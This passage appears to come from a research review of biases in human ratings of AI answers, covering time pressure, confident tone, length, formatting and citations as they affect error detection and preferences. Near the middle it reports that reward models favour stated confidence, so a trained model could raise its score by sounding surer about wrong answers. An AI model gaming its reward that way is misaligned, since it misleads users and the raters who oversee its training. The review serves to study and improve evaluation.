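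In the timed version, 48.2% of answers were correct, while in the untimed version 91.2% matched the accepted answer. Guessing would give 25%. If people either found the answer or guessed at random, they found it for about 31% of questions with the time limit and 88% without it.

Lack of effort probably explains little of this gap. Pang and colleagues included easy questions that a quick search could answer, such as who spoke a particular line, and people under the 45-second limit got 83.8% of those right. They also earned a bonus for each correct answer. Both versions drew on the same pool of people, so ability did not differ between them.

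Even so, the gap does not isolate the effect of time, because Pang and colleagues did not assign people at random to the timed or untimed version. They also paid the question writers extra for questions that most people missed under the time limit but answered correctly without it, so the test was designed to produce a large gap. The untimed answers also helped determine which answer counted as correct, which raises the untimed score somewhat. Untimed readers still clearly did well, since the majority vote of three new readers was right 93.5% of the time in a separate check.

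Practice made up for some of the missing time. Timed accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because people found better ways to search. An employer who tests a time limit on experienced raters may therefore overestimate how well it will work for new ones.

The test is weak evidence about surface cues, because the wrong options did not consistently look better than the right ones. Always choosing the option that shared the most words with the text would have scored 26.6%, barely better than guessing. The results suggest that *a* falls sharply when time is short, but they do not show whether *b* changes.

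In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) assigned 760 Americans to judge 32 news headlines, half of them true, with either no time limit or six seconds per headline. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgement and lost it if they were late. Accuracy was 72.7% without the limit and 69.6% with it. Hurried participants did worse on both true and false headlines, and there was no credible change in their overall tendency to call headlines false.

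Sultan and colleagues also found that people were more likely to call a headline true if it seemed familiar or suited their politics, neither of which involves checking the claim. Under time pressure, the effect of politics stayed the same and the effect of familiarity shrank by about 11%, while the ability to tell true from false fell by about 18%. These shortcuts kept most or all of their influence, roughly as the model assumes, although both declines were small. Length and formatting are also different cues from familiarity and political fit, so time pressure may change their influence differently.

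The drop of three points is probably a poor guide to what happens with long answers. Six seconds was only slightly less than the typical judgement time of 6.9 seconds in an untimed pilot study, whereas 15 minutes is less than a quarter of the 66 minutes in the worked example. A few more seconds with a headline also add little for someone relying on memory and plausibility, but a rater who loses 50 minutes loses the time for dozens of searches.

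Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, put participants under more strain. They recruited 1,012 people, most of whom judged each of 16 political headlines twice. For the first judgement, these participants had seven seconds, about the average reading time, and had to remember a pattern of five dots while they decided. They then judged the same headline again, taking as long as they liked, with nothing to remember. A comparison group judged every headline once, without any limit.

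People believed false headlines more in their rushed first judgements than after reconsidering, but belief in true headlines did not change in the same way. A comparison group that saw each headline only once, without being rushed, also tended to believe false headlines less than the rushed participants did. This makes it less likely that the improvement came only from seeing the headline a second time. Rushed participants were less willing than this group to believe true headlines that went against their politics.

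The two news studies differed in which errors they linked to haste. Sultan and colleagues found that people under time pressure accepted more false claims and rejected more true ones, while Bago and colleagues mainly found more acceptance of false claims. Bago and colleagues also gave participants a memory task, which may explain the difference, but they always combined it with the time limit, so their results can't show how much each contributed. The combination is realistic in one respect, because raters often have other things to keep in mind, such as long guidelines and a second answer.

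None of these studies asked people to compare two AI answers. A direct test would randomly give raters a short or a long time limit on the same pairs, some with planted errors. It would report pairs where surface cues favour the correct answer separately from pairs where they favour the wrong one. The second group would be the most informative, because if haste only adds noise, rushed raters should still choose the correct answer at least half the time. If they choose it less than half the time, while raters with ample time choose it more than half the time, then haste has shifted their judgement toward surface cues.

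### Telling a lack of time from a lack of expertise or motivation

Raters who don't know the subject, or don't care about the result, can produce much the same labels as raters who are short of time. All three conditions lower *a* in the model and leave the surface cue in place.

Wood and colleagues showed this for knowledge. They asked 120 students to list what they knew about preserving the environment and what they had done to preserve it. One or two weeks later, the students read an interview with someone who opposed preservation and gave three arguments, either strong or weak. Each argument was either about 80 words long or about 160, with essentially the same information in both versions.

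Students who had listed the least moved about 1.5 points further towards the speaker, on a 15-point scale, after reading the long version than after the short one. Argument strength did not significantly affect their opinions. Students who had listed the most moved about 1.1 points further for strong arguments than for weak ones, and length hardly affected them. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each combination of conditions had only 8 to 14 students, and the overall test of whether length affected the groups differently was not statistically significant.

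The less knowledgeable students could still recognise a good argument. When Wood and colleagues asked how valid the message was, these students rated the strong arguments about four points higher than the weak ones, again on a 15-point scale. Even so, their opinions followed the length of the message. A rater comparing AI answers could similarly mark one as better argued and still prefer the longer one overall.

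Low motivation has a similar effect. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), students were swayed mostly by the quality of the arguments when the issue affected them personally, and by the speaker's expertise when it did not. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) found that when the task seemed unimportant, the credibility of the source alone determined people's attitudes, however strong or weak the arguments were.

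However, people can care about a subject without wanting to judge it correctly. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined the available studies and found that the effect of involvement depended on its kind. When an issue affected outcomes that people wanted for themselves, strong arguments persuaded them more and weak ones persuaded them less, though the second effect was less consistent. When an issue touched on their enduring values, they became harder to persuade. A rater with strong political views may care a great deal about an item and still not check it carefully.

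An employer can find out which problem it has by changing one condition at a time and checking whether raters choose the correct answer more often in conflicting pairs. The table shows what the accounts above predict if only one thing is missing. These predictions are not measured results.

| Change | Raters lack time | Raters lack expertise | Raters lack motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time allowance, paid by the hour | Clear improvement | Little change | Little change; many still finish early |
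| Relevant source supplied | Some improvement, because each check is quicker | Clear improvement if the source is readable | Little change |
| Bonus for correct choices on items with known answers | Little change | Little change | Clear improvement |
| Items with errors that anyone could spot in seconds | Mostly correct already | Mostly correct already | Often wrong |

If most judgements end just before the time limit, the limit is probably too short. Extending it is unlikely to help much when raters finish with plenty of time left, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did. Early finishes don't show whether raters lack expertise or motivation, because someone who can't follow an answer about astrophysics may give up as quickly as someone who isn't trying.

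Fixed payment per item makes it hard to separate the effects of time and motivation, because it puts raters under time pressure even without a timer. The first row of the table therefore specifies hourly pay. If the employer extended the time limit but kept the same payment per item, raters might continue to rush, and the employer could wrongly conclude that they had always had enough time.

Careful judgement requires time, knowledge and motivation together, so a rater who lacks more than one of them may not improve when given only one. A generalist rating an answer about drug regulation may do no better with 60 minutes than with 15, and a source document may not help if she has no time to read it. The employer can test for this by randomly assigning raters to four groups that receive the longer limit, the source document, both or neither.

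## Confident tone and missed factual errors

A rater who doesn't check a date has little to judge it by except the wording, and assertive wording makes a wrong date easier to accept. Hosking and colleagues found detailed early evidence of this in two experiments with models from 2023.

### Which errors lower a quality score

The first experiment used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in each text, including factual mistakes, self-contradiction, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important.

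Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to see which errors went with low scores. This method predicts the overall score from the ten error marks and gives zero weight to marks that add little. Each remaining weight is the predicted drop in score, in points, when that error is present. Six errors kept some weight. The other four were also the rarest, so the regression gives little evidence of how raters would treat them.

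Crowdworkers marked factual errors more often than refusals, so rarity doesn't explain why errors weighed so much less. Poor detection may explain part of the difference. The regression counts a text as accurate if the crowdworkers missed its mistake, and the second experiment suggests that they missed most mistakes. The low weight could therefore mean that raters noticed errors and forgave them, or that they didn't notice them.

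To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included texts that answered a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored these below the proper answer more than 97% of the time, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a quick impression of a text and let it influence their judgement of each error. If so, asking about accuracy separately doesn't ensure that raters judge it separately. This may also be partly why crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about refusals.

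When crowdworkers went through the list of errors before giving an overall score, almost every kind of error correlated more strongly with that score.

### How tone changed the number of errors raters found

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked five models for answers in four styles: authoritative and knowledgeable, cautious and unsure, simple, and complex. A fifth set of answers had no style instruction. Crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers without seeing the instructions. Another group rated how assertive and complex the answers were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

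The instructions could also have changed how many mistakes the models made. If a model told to sound knowledgeable became more accurate, crowdworkers would be right to mark fewer errors. The researchers therefore annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves and used their own marks to estimate the true error rates. The table gives the results for factual errors.

| Hidden instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as wrong | Answers researchers marked as wrong | Most that crowdworkers can have caught |
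|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The last column divides the first percentage by the second. The result is a maximum because it assumes that every answer the crowdworkers marked really was wrong. The false positive rate, meaning the share of wrong answers that crowdworkers accepted, was therefore at least 43% when the tone was cautious and at least 91% when it was assertive.

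Crowdworkers marked the most factual errors in cautious answers and the fewest in assertive ones, but the researchers found half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones. Anyone who used only the crowdworkers' marks to choose between the two styles would have picked the less accurate one. The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

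The researchers' error rates are rough. Their 300 examples come to about 60 per style, and fewer after they removed refusals, so 12.5% is about six wrong answers and 24.6% is about fourteen. Chance could produce a difference of that size. But the masking effect doesn't depend on that difference. Even if 19% of answers had been wrong in both styles, crowdworkers could have caught at most 37% of the errors in cautious answers and 12% in assertive ones.

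Individual raters probably did somewhat better than these figures suggest, because Hosking and colleagues combined several judgements of each answer by majority vote. If each of four raters independently had a 30% chance of spotting an error, and a tie counted as half an error, the combined record would show only about 22% of the errors.

Crowdworkers also missed repetition in assertive answers, marking it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. Noticing repetition takes careful reading but no outside source, so raters can miss errors in confident text even when they have everything they need to find them. Complex language had a similar effect on how often crowdworkers marked repetition, but they marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

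### Why the study doesn't isolate time pressure

Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers checked for errors, and the median worker earned more than £13 an hour, which implies less than 2 minutes 50 seconds per pair. In that time a worker had to read the prompt and two answers and look for seven kinds of error, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. That probably left time for one quick search at most. Low detection rates are to be expected in so little time, but everyone worked for the same pay. The experiment therefore shows that raters who are probably hurried miss errors because of a confident tone, but not whether they would miss fewer if they had longer.

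The researchers who supplied the expert marks also knew what they were testing, and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Leaving out refusals is another problem, because the cautious instruction increased them from 3.5% to 24%. The cautious answers that remained were those a model still attempted, perhaps because the questions were easier. Including the refusals led to much the same conclusions.

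The hidden instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone, so the assertive answers might contain errors that are harder to spot in any tone. To rule this out, an experiment has to keep the content fixed and change only the words that express confidence.

### Changing only the wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 800 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a picture with a short scenario, an AI model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then randomly assigned the wording to be hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

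Participants reported an error in 50.4% of hedged cases, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. After allowing for the type of error, confident wording cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. These percentages seem to include cases with sound reasoning, since participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases. Part of the drop may therefore be due to fewer false alarms, which would mean that a confident tone makes people less willing to report problems in general, as well as less able to find them.

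Tone had no significant effect on how much participants trusted the model or agreed with its verdict. An employer who asked raters only whether they trusted an answer would have missed the effect that tone did have.

Participants spent a median of 6.8 minutes on a single item, and Park and colleagues excluded anyone who finished in under 60 seconds. This suggests that tone can affect error detection even without a severe time limit. More time may reduce the effect by letting raters check the answers, but may not remove it.

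Tone had less effect than the model's verdict on how many contradictions participants reported. They reported 55% when the verdict matched the answer most people would give, and 82% when it didn't. People seem to read reasoning more critically when they dislike its conclusion, so a rater may miss errors even in a hedged answer because she agrees with it.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a much larger effect of wording on a simpler task. In the study, 210 people read the exchange between two partners solving a puzzle and judged whether one of them had placed the right piece. They accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves when the message was generic, 57.1% when it described the move, and 36.4% when it was hedged. People who could see the board accepted 30.1%, so hedging helped almost as much as showing them the evidence.

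More than half of that improvement might come from the description alone, because the hedged messages also seem to have been more detailed than the generic ones. Hedges also have to appear in the right places, because if every message sounds doubtful, people will reject more correct moves along with the wrong ones. In this study, hedging helped people tell right moves from wrong ones, but another version that hedged according to a measure of the model's uncertainty did not produce the same gain. Participants who saw that version accepted 50.2% of the wrong moves.

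### Plain statements count as confident ones

An AI answer can sound confident without words like "definitely". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, only about 10% of the time when it hedged, and nearly 90% of the time when it gave no sign of confidence either way.

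Models rarely hedge unless asked to. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions with a standard prompt, only 5% of the answers expressed any confidence or doubt. A rater who takes the absence of such expressions as a sign of certainty will therefore read almost every answer as certain.

A confident tone is an unreliable sign that an answer is correct. When Zhou and colleagues asked 2023 models to express their certainty, 53% of the answers that sounded certain were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Guessing would give 25%. Tone was therefore somewhat informative, but a rater who accepted every confident answer would have been wrong almost half the time. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's text was and how certain the model was internally, so tone was almost no guide to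 the model's own confidence.

People can learn how far to trust a model's wording if someone tells them when the model was wrong. In a longer game, participants answered 50 questions and saw the result after each one. They made the right choice 97% of the time when confident wording always went with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones. Five confident mistakes among the first 20 questions lowered that rate to 86% on later questions, even though the wording was reliable from then on. Commercial raters may not get this feedback on each item, and without it they can't discover that a fluent model is often wrong.

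An interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said they would assume a very confident chatbot had verified its answer. One interview can't show how common this belief is, but a rater who holds it has a reason to skip checking when time is short.

### Studies that found little or no effect

The wording of a hedge may matter as much as its presence when people judge an answer. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on answers to search questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made users' own answers more accurate and lowered their confidence in the model. Impersonal hedges, without an "I", had no significant effect on the ratings. A study that mixes the two forms could therefore easily underestimate the effect of first-person hedges.

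*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a clearer null result. Participants who saw indicators of a model's uncertainty rated their confidence in its answers at 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, about the same as the 3.58 for those who saw none. One display, which marked uncertainty on individual words or parts of words, led people to agree with the model more often. The indicators were added to the answers without changing their wording, so the result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues. But it is a reason not to assume that any sign of doubt will make raters check more carefully.

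Confidence can also lead people to wrongly reject an AI's judgment. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports this effect for accusations, not for the ordinary factual answers that raters usually compare. People may resist a confident claim when accepting it means blaming someone.

The experiments agree most closely that confident wording tends to make raters find fewer errors when their task is to find them. The effect ranges from under seven percentage points between neutral and confident wording in Park and colleagues' study to more than forty between generic and hedged messages in the puzzle game.

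### Whether raters prefer confident answers

Preference labels record which answer a rater preferred, not whether the rater missed an error. In the experiment with hidden instructions, Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and its overall quality score. The correlation for complexity was 0.53. As they point out, these correlations don't show whether raters like assertive answers or find good answers more assertive.

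Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four collections of comparisons that developers had used to train a reward model. Raters in these collections marked down expressions of doubt but did not favour expressions of certainty. They chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with words like "certainly". They chose hedged answers 8% less often than those confident answers and 9% less often than plain ones.

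Marking down hedged answers may be reasonable in many cases, since a model that hedges may also give a vaguer or less accurate answer. Zhou and colleagues did not compare hedged and plain versions of the same answer, so we can't tell from their figures whether raters disliked the hedging itself or the weaker content that usually comes with it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that raters' preference for confident answers varies between datasets. After controlling for length, they estimated that answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset were 14 percentage points less likely to win if they expressed uncertainty or deflected the question. In the Reddit data, definitive, unqualified answers were 8 points more likely to win. In PRISM, where raters discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, answers that asserted definitive opinions were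 8 points less likely to win.

The difference is plausible, because a reader who asks for advice may want a clear recommendation, while a reader who raises abortion may not want a chatbot to take sides. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their estimates mostly concern advice and opinion. They are poor evidence about how raters treat hedging about facts such as a date or a dose. An employer who finds a penalty for hedging in one set of labels may find no penalty, or a preference for hedging, in another.

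Replacing human raters with AI judges may not solve the problem. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), three AI judges favoured answers that focused on concrete structures and processes over answers that embraced uncertainty, while human raters tended to prefer the opposite. An employer also can't rely on people to say which style helps them most. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested several ways of presenting information to people who were judging claims, and the style they liked best did not reliably improve their accuracy.

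### How labels can make models more assertive

If labels penalize doubt, RLHF should produce models that sound more certain. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this. At the same quality score, answers from Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, seemed more assertive than answers from the other models. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive for its quality. But the two models differ in size, maker and training data, and Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, using a different method. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

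Zhou and colleagues also compared versions of models from the same family. The original version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and one trained on example answers hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2 changed in the same direction between its original version and the one trained on both examples and human preferences. Versions within a family avoid many of the differences between Llama 2 and Command, but they may still differ in more than their use of RLHF.

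They also tested a reward model directly, by scoring the openings of answers about capital cities. Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedged openings averaged −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. The preference in the labels is nowhere near that strong. The gap may be so large because the reward model scored fragments with no answer in them, unlike anything in its training data, so only the gap's direction is informative.

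*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on complete answers that were identical except for a numerical confidence score added at the end. The reward models consistently gave higher scores to the versions that stated more confidence, whether the original answer had won or lost its comparison. A language model trained against such a reward model can therefore earn a higher score by stating more confidence in a wrong answer, without correcting it.

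## Length, formatting and the look of thoroughness

Raters can judge length faster than tone, because they can see which of two answers is longer before reading either. Most studies find that people prefer the longer one. That may be sensible, since a longer answer often covers more of the question, so it is hard to show when raters have chosen a longer answer that isn't better.

### How often the longer answer wins

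In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers gave longer texts higher quality scores, up to the length at which the texts became repetitive.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected about 90,000 human judgements of AI answers in ten Indian languages. Raters worked on smartphones, spent about five minutes on each judgement and recorded a spoken reason for each comparison. They slightly preferred the longer answer, and this preference grew as the gap in length widened. When the gap was 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer answer in about 60% of the same pairs, and people did so slightly more often. Beyond 100 words the preference weakened. Watts and colleagues had capped answers at 300 words and suspected that the longest ones contained gibberish because models wrote these languages less well.

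In both studies, the preference for longer answers weakened at lengths where the answers themselves may have become worse. Neither study shows how long a well-written answer can get before raters tire of it. Newer models can write much more text without repeating themselves, so the preference may now hold up to greater lengths.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 votes from visitors to a public website who compared answers from AI systems that could search the web. In a Bradley–Terry model, length had a coefficient of 0.334, which means that an answer one unit longer on the study's normalised scale has a 58% chance of beating an otherwise evenly matched one. For simple factual questions the coefficient was 0.156, or a 54% chance. Visitors seem to care less about length when a short answer is enough, which suggests that they weren't simply choosing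 the longer answer.

### When a preference for length is a bias

Suppose someone asks how to appeal a parking fine. A 300-word answer gives the deadline and the address, and a 600-word answer adds what evidence to include and what happens if the appeal fails. A rater who prefers the longer answer is judging well. But if the extra 300 words only repeat the deadline in an introduction and a summary, preferring the longer answer is a bias.

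Longer answers can also contain more false claims, which raters can easily miss. At the 21% error rate in the data from Niwa and colleagues, an answer with 20 claims would contain about 4 false ones, and an answer with 40 would contain about 8. The 16 or so extra true claims may or may not make up for the 4 extra false ones. A rater who checks nothing sees 20 more claims and no more errors. A short time limit can therefore make longer answers look better than they are, even to a rater who only wants useful information.

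To show length bias, a study ideally compares two answers to the same question that differ in length but are equally correct and useful, with the same tone and formatting. Such pairs are hard to write. A study can instead ask raters about something that extra words can't improve, such as whether the final answer is right, or adjust statistically for differences in content, though the adjustment is only as good as the measure of content.

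In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed two collections of comparisons between AI answers to scientific questions. The larger has 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. They adjusted statistically for which models wrote the answers, for the answers' citations and for how much content each answer had that the other lacked. With these adjustments, length made no significant difference to which answer won. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's length advantage lowered its chance of winning by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, while the same increase in unique content raised it by 4.2 points.

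The smaller collection has only 169 usable comparisons, from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. In it, the same increase in length raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points, while unique content had no significant effect. All 169 pairs came from the same two models, and the analysis didn't adjust for which model wrote which answer. If one model's answers were both better and longer, their quality would appear as an effect of length. The larger collection is better evidence, and it suggests that experts who can open the cited sources may not favour length for its own sake.

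### The same answer with a longer explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) came closest to isolating the effect of length. In one experiment, 179 people each saw 40 questions with an AI system's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answer came with no explanation (about 9 words in all), a short one (typically 24 to 34 words) or a long one (64 to 115 words). Each participant saw a question only once, and the explanation shown with it varied between participants. Each length came in three tones, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", to separate the effect of length from that of assertiveness.

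People became more confident in the answers each time the explanations got longer, but they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, they gave the correct one the higher probability of being right 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing.

The AI's answer stayed the same, so a longer explanation could not make it more correct. The long versions contained more reasons, which a knowledgeable reader could have used to find a flaw. Most of these participants lacked that knowledge, and Steyvers and colleagues asked those with trivia questions not to look anything up. Pay of about $12 an hour implies that participants spent roughly a minute on each multiple-choice question and less than 40 seconds on each trivia question. A longer explanation might help a specialist who has time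 to check it, but it probably only makes a generalist with a minute to spare more confident.

### Short correct answers against long wrong ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some had planted factual errors while others had spelling or grammar mistakes. Wu and Aji then reviewed the answers and corrected any that didn't match the intended version. Some of the major errors were absurd; one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

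A group of 377 crowdworkers compared the versions in pairs, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table gives the results as Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
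| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 |

Crowdworkers penalised brevity more than factual errors. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while several major errors lowered a long answer's rating by only 66. Based on these ratings, a long answer with major errors would score 58% against a short correct one. Based on expert ratings, it would score 31%, although those ratings are less precise because they come from far fewer comparisons.

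The crowdworkers may not have read everything. They had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but two 100-word answers take about 50 seconds to read. Experts took about two minutes per pair. The extra time may have helped them, but they were also more educated and perhaps more careful, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of time alone.

A 100-word answer can also give more useful detail than a 50-word one. Wu and Aji note that "the level of detail" was one of the criteria, so raters who preferred longer answers were partly following instructions. In a second round, raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Among answers with no planted errors, crowdworkers still rated the long ones 93 points higher for accuracy than the short ones, and experts rated them 140 points higher. Length apparently made the answers look more accurate as well as more detailed.

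Asking about accuracy separately did little to help crowdworkers find errors in short answers. They rated 50-word answers with several major errors almost as accurate as correct answers of the same length.

### Whether raters catch more errors at a medium length

The evidence so far concerns how much people like or trust longer text. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how length relates to people's ability to notice a mistake. They gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems from a modified version of the Watson–Glaser test of critical thinking, which asks, for example, whether a statement depends on an assumption. Each problem came with an explanation and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and participants judged whether the response was correct. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning.

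The explanations ran from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70. Friedman and colleagues divided them into thirds by length, then estimated how often participants judged the explanations in each third correctly.

| Length | Wrong responses caught (95% interval) | Correct responses accepted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
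| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The false positive rate was therefore about 75% for short explanations, 46% for medium ones and 69% for long ones. The intervals are too wide to show that an employer could improve error detection by keeping answers to a moderate length. The true detection rate could be as low as 36% for medium explanations and as high as 49% for long ones, which would reverse their order.

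The intervals may even be too narrow. The seven wrong responses were split across three groups, with only two or three in each, so one easily spotted mistake could account for the medium group's advantage. Each problem had an explanation of only one length, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of the problem. The statistical model allowed for differences between problems but not between participants, although each person judged all 15 problems.

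These explanations are too short to show what happens with answers of 500 words or more. An average reader finishes the longest explanation in 38 seconds but needs more than four minutes to read two 500-word answers. The planted mistake was also always in the conclusion, so participants could find it by comparing the last line with the reasoning above it, and some noticed such a switch. A wrong date in the fourth paragraph of a long answer may not contradict anything else in the answer, so a rater would need a source and time to check it. Friedman and colleagues didn't measure reading time and call for experiments that do.

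### Wrong answers that look comprehensive

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues studied longer material and gave participants tools to check it. They compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In a sample of 517 questions, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% contained unnecessary material.

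Twelve programmers, nearly all of them students, then compared pairs of answers for 20 minutes. They averaged about five pairs, or four minutes per pair. They could search the web and run code, and all of them tested part of at least one answer. They still failed to identify 39% of the wrong answers. In interviews, seven of the twelve said they missed errors because the explanations were logical, comprehensive and easy to read, while six mentioned a lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found that participants most often missed errors when verifying them required running code or reading long documentation.

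Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. But ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions incorrectly, so someone who chose its answers without regard to correctness would have picked wrong ones about 63% of the time. With so few participants, 77% is not clearly different from 63%. The result does suggest that when participants preferred ChatGPT's answer, correctness had little influence on their choice.

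Comprehensiveness is also a less certain explanation than the interviews suggest. Participants rated ChatGPT's answers only slightly more comprehensive than people's, at 3.98 against 3.89 out of 5. Kabir and colleagues showed both in the same fonts and code style, which rules out those differences as explanations, but ChatGPT's answers kept their formal tone and orderly structure. Any of these features could have made a wrong answer convincing. People don't always know what persuaded them, so a rater who writes "more thorough" may have chosen the answer for another reason.

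### Lists, bold text and citations

Formatting can make an answer look thorough without adding a word. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favour certain formats, including lists, bold text, links and emojis. The researchers significantly biased a reward model by using training data in which less than 1% of the examples were biased. In a dataset of 40,000 comparisons, that would be fewer than 400 labels. Training can exploit such a bias, because changing an answer's formatting is usually easier than improving its content.

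Formatting also has real uses, so weaker evidence that raters prefer it could reflect either its appearance or its usefulness. When Watts and colleagues read through some examples, they noticed that people tended to prefer answers with good formatting, everyday language and examples, all of which can make an answer easier to understand. An experiment could separate the look of a list from its usefulness by showing raters the same sentences with and without bullet points and asking which version is more accurate. Raters who chose the bulleted version would be responding to its appearance.

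Citations are a more complicated cue because raters can check the evidence they point to. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues analysed, answers with more citations were more likely to win. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used an AI system to judge whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were linked to winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Answers with more cited claims may also be longer or more informative, so these coefficients don't show that the citations themselves won the votes.

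Probably few visitors opened the cited pages. Answers contained about six citations on average, so a pair had around twelve. At half a minute each, checking them would take six minutes, which is more than many raters have for the whole item.

The researchers in Hou and colleagues' larger collection had different preferences. They were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more citations, by 3.5 points per standard deviation, and slightly more likely to choose one that drew on a wider range of sources, by 1.8 points. The measure of range depends on how evenly the citations are spread. An answer that cites six papers once each scores 2.6, while an answer that cites one paper five times and another once scores 0.65. Annotators in the smaller collection had the same two preferences and also penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list.

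Raters can spot a mismatched reference list without opening any source, and it is a fair warning that a citation may be invented. Some surface cues are therefore worth teaching to raters who have little time. But a tidy list is weak evidence that the citations are sound, because a model can cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't support.

Hou and colleagues also ran a test on AI judges in which they changed only the answers' reference lists, a control that most of the human studies lack. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Swapping the web links between references lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although the swapped links led to the wrong sources. The judges couldn't open the links, and a human rater who doesn't have time to open them is in much the same position.

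### What each study held fixed

The table compares the studies by how well they deal with the objection that longer or fuller answers may simply be better.

| Study | Held fixed or adjusted for | What else could explain the result | Isolates the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues: length | Nothing relevant | Better content in longer texts | No |
| Watts and colleagues: length | Nothing relevant | Better content, or gibberish in the longest answers | No |
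| Miroyan and colleagues: length and citations | Some features, by statistics | More useful content | No |
| Hou and colleagues: length and citations | Unique content in both collections, and the models in the larger one, by statistics | Quality of the content | Partly |
| Kabir and colleagues: comprehensiveness | Fonts and code style | Tone, structure and length | No |
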